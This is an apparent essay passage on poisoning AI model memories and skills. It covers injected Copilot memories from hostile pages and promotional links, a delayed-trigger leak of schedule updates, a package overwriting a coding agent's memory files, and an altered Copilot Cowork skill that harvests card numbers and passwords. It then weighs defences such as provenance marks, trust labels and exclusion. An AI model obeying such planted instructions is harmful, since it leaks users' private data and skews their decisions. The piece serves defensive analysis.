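| Memory | The user, the assistant, and outsiders whose pages, files or links it processes | Usually one user |
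| Skills | The user, and anyone who can change the folder that holds them | Everyone who runs the skill |

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) explains that memory lets an agent recall details relevant to its current task without rereading everything. Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot would use chat history to personalize its answers, and later set the general release for mid-September 2026. What a user writes in a chat can therefore influence later answers even if the user never asks Copilot to remember it.

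Måløy's first post, from June 2026, showed how an outsider could add a memory. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a hostile web page, the page could make Copilot save a memory she hadn't asked for. iTnews reports that the memory persisted across her web and work sessions until she deleted it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw for all its customers.

The promotional links that Microsoft (2026) reported in February also targeted assistants' memories. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different attempts by 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Clicking a link opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools make it easy for website owners to add these links to their pages.

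The figures count attempts, and Microsoft says the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, so the figures don't show how many memories were changed. A remembered recommendation could also help people other than the company that planted it. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers post there.

Such cases are hard to investigate because the harm comes some time after the malicious text is planted. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. An investigator who examined only the conversation where the schedule leaked might never find the document.

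Microsoft says Copilot now removes suspected instructions before saving a memory, checks each explicit request to save one against what the user seems to want, and records the change in the company's audit logs. The logs should help most with an investigation like the one just described, if someone keeps them long enough. The checks face the same difficulty as other screens, because an instruction to remember a good supplier may be exactly what the user wants. In August, researchers at Varonis published another chain of Copilot flaws, including lasting memory poisoning, that Microsoft had already patched (TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

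Unlike a poisoned shared file, a poisoned memory usually affects only one person's answers, but it can still mislead others through the documents that person writes. If a finance director's assistant remembers one supplier as the most reliable, it may favour that supplier in a report that the whole board reads, and the board won't be able to tell why from the report's sources.

Coding agents also have memories, some of which are ordinary files. Cisco demonstrated an attack in which a programmer asked Claude to set up a project and approved installing a software package. The package then overwrote the agent's memory files for all of the programmer's projects, and the change survived restarts. The package's author could write to the agent's memory without an account at the programmer's company.

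### Skills

A skill is more powerful than a memory because it is meant to contain instructions for the agent. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks, stores each user's skills in that user's OneDrive. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) recounts a conference talk by the security firm Altered Security about an attack on these skills.

The victim in the demonstration was an invented finance director whose skill summarized newsletters from her private Gmail account every morning. The attacker tricked her into granting access to her OneDrive and replaced the skill with an altered version. The new version still delivered the newsletters, but it also collected personal details from her mail, including a credit card number and temporary passwords, and saved them in a file in the same OneDrive, where the attacker could read them. The attacker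 never had access to her Gmail, so this was another confused deputy attack. The agent did not refuse, because it was only saving a file to its user's own storage.

This is a better case for the sceptics than Måløy's, because the attacker had to break in first. Altered Security also acknowledged that the attack took a lot of trial and error and worked for only about two months. Yet the break-in alone would have given the attacker her files but not her private mail. Cutting off the stolen access would have stopped the attacker from collecting the results, but the altered skill would have kept gathering her private data every morning.

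Heil recommends treating skills like program code, with owners, reviews and a record of changes. That seems practical, because the original skill in the demonstration was 523 bytes, about a short paragraph, and a company will have far fewer skills than documents. The same approach would be unworkable for memories, which an assistant may update many times a day.

### Marking, labelling and excluding

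A company can mark text that an assistant has written. Måløy suggests that generated documents include a record of their sources and the model's edits. TechRadar notes that this wouldn't prevent an attack but would make it traceable afterwards. In the earlier example, the quarterly report would list the market analysis among its sources, which would at least show that the finance analyst hadn't worked alone.

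The mark is easy to add but also easy to lose, for example when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. It also becomes less informative as people use assistants more. If Copilot corrects the spelling in one report and drafts another from a stranger's file, the label "AI-assisted" is true of both. The mark is useful only if it lists the sources and someone reads the list.

A stricter method gives each new document the trust level of its least trusted source, as information-flow labels do within a session. The quarterly report would then count as untrusted no matter who saved it, and so would the budget plan. Microsoft's fix for Outlook depends on a simple label of this kind. Måløy's second post showed that outside emails could make Copilot misstate meeting times, put internal material into replies to an attacker, or falsely report that the company was under cyberattack. According to Microsoft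 Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), customers are protected only if they switch on a setting that tags mail from external senders, so that the software can isolate it before Copilot processes it. The advisory, dated July 14, records no known exploitation.

Tagging an email is easy, because it arrives from outside. With documents, the trouble is that the label spreads. Suppose 2% of the firm's files are untrusted and the assistant drafts each new document from five files chosen at random. The share of new documents with at least one untrusted source is

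1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

If people draft the next round entirely from those documents, the share rises to 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, and in the round after that to 1 − 0.98¹²⁵, or about 92%. Real documents don't come in neat rounds, and people reuse some files far more than others. But without a way to raise a document's level again, most of the firm's writing would eventually count as untrusted. To raise the level, someone has to check the document. Checking all 400 documents a week at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours, so the firm could check only the few that others will rely on.

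The simplest way to break the loop is to exclude AI-written documents from retrieval. The firm could save them on a SharePoint site hidden from Copilot, and move a document to the main library once a named person has approved it. The saleswoman's guide then wouldn't have become a source for her colleague, at least until somebody who knew about deliveries had read it.

Exclusion has a different drawback, which is that it often removes the documents people want. If an assistant writes the minutes of every meeting, those minutes may be the only record of what people decided there, and an assistant that can't search them will seem useless to someone who missed the meeting. Exclusion is also incomplete, because an employee can still attach a hidden report to her next draft by hand, or paste a paragraph from it into her own page, where the software will treat it as human writing.

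For high-stakes subjects such as bank details and safety limits, the firm is better off excluding unapproved AI text, even though some questions will then go unanswered. For everything else, a list of sources is probably worth having even if few people read it, because the firm will need it after the first serious mistake.

### Measuring the spread

Microsoft's 50 promotional attempts are a count of planting, and Måløy's attack is proof that copying can happen. Neither is a measurement of spread. For that, a company needs two averages. Let *n* be the number of later documents that people draft from a file with the assistant's help, and *p* the share of those into which the planted text passes. Each affected file then leads on average to

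*R* = *n* × *p*

new ones. If *R* is below 1, the spread dies out, and the expected total, including the first file, is 1/(1 − *R*). With *n* at 4 and *p* at 20%, *R* is 0.8 and the total is five files. With *p* at 30%, *R* is 1.2 and the spread grows, slowly at first. The tenth round adds about six files and the twentieth about 38.

Averages can mislead because people draft hundreds of documents from a standard template and none from most other files. If people draft 200 documents a year from one template, about two will be affected even if *p* is only 1%. Templates and regular reports are the first files to protect.

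A company could estimate *n* from the logs it already has, by counting how often its assistant used each file as a source for something that someone then saved. Estimating *p* takes an experiment. Researchers could write 20 harmless made-up facts, such as the colours of products that don't exist, and put each in a document of the kind the firm receives from outside. Volunteers in several departments would use these documents in their normal work for three months. Half would work with the assistant and half without, since people also copy from one another. The researchers should leave hidden instructions that copy themselves out of this trial, but could test them in a closed copy of the firm's system.

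Every month, the researchers would search the firm's files, memories and skills for the made-up facts. For each one found, they would record how many steps it was from the original document, whether a person or the assistant had copied it, and whose name was on the file. They would also use the account of an employee who had no access to the original document to ask the assistant about each fact. If the assistant had given none of the facts after three months, the firm could keep using its list of who can write to each source as a fair guide to who can influence whom. If the assistant gave the colour of a product that doesn't exist and cited a colleague's report, the list would be incomplete, and so would any permission review based on it.
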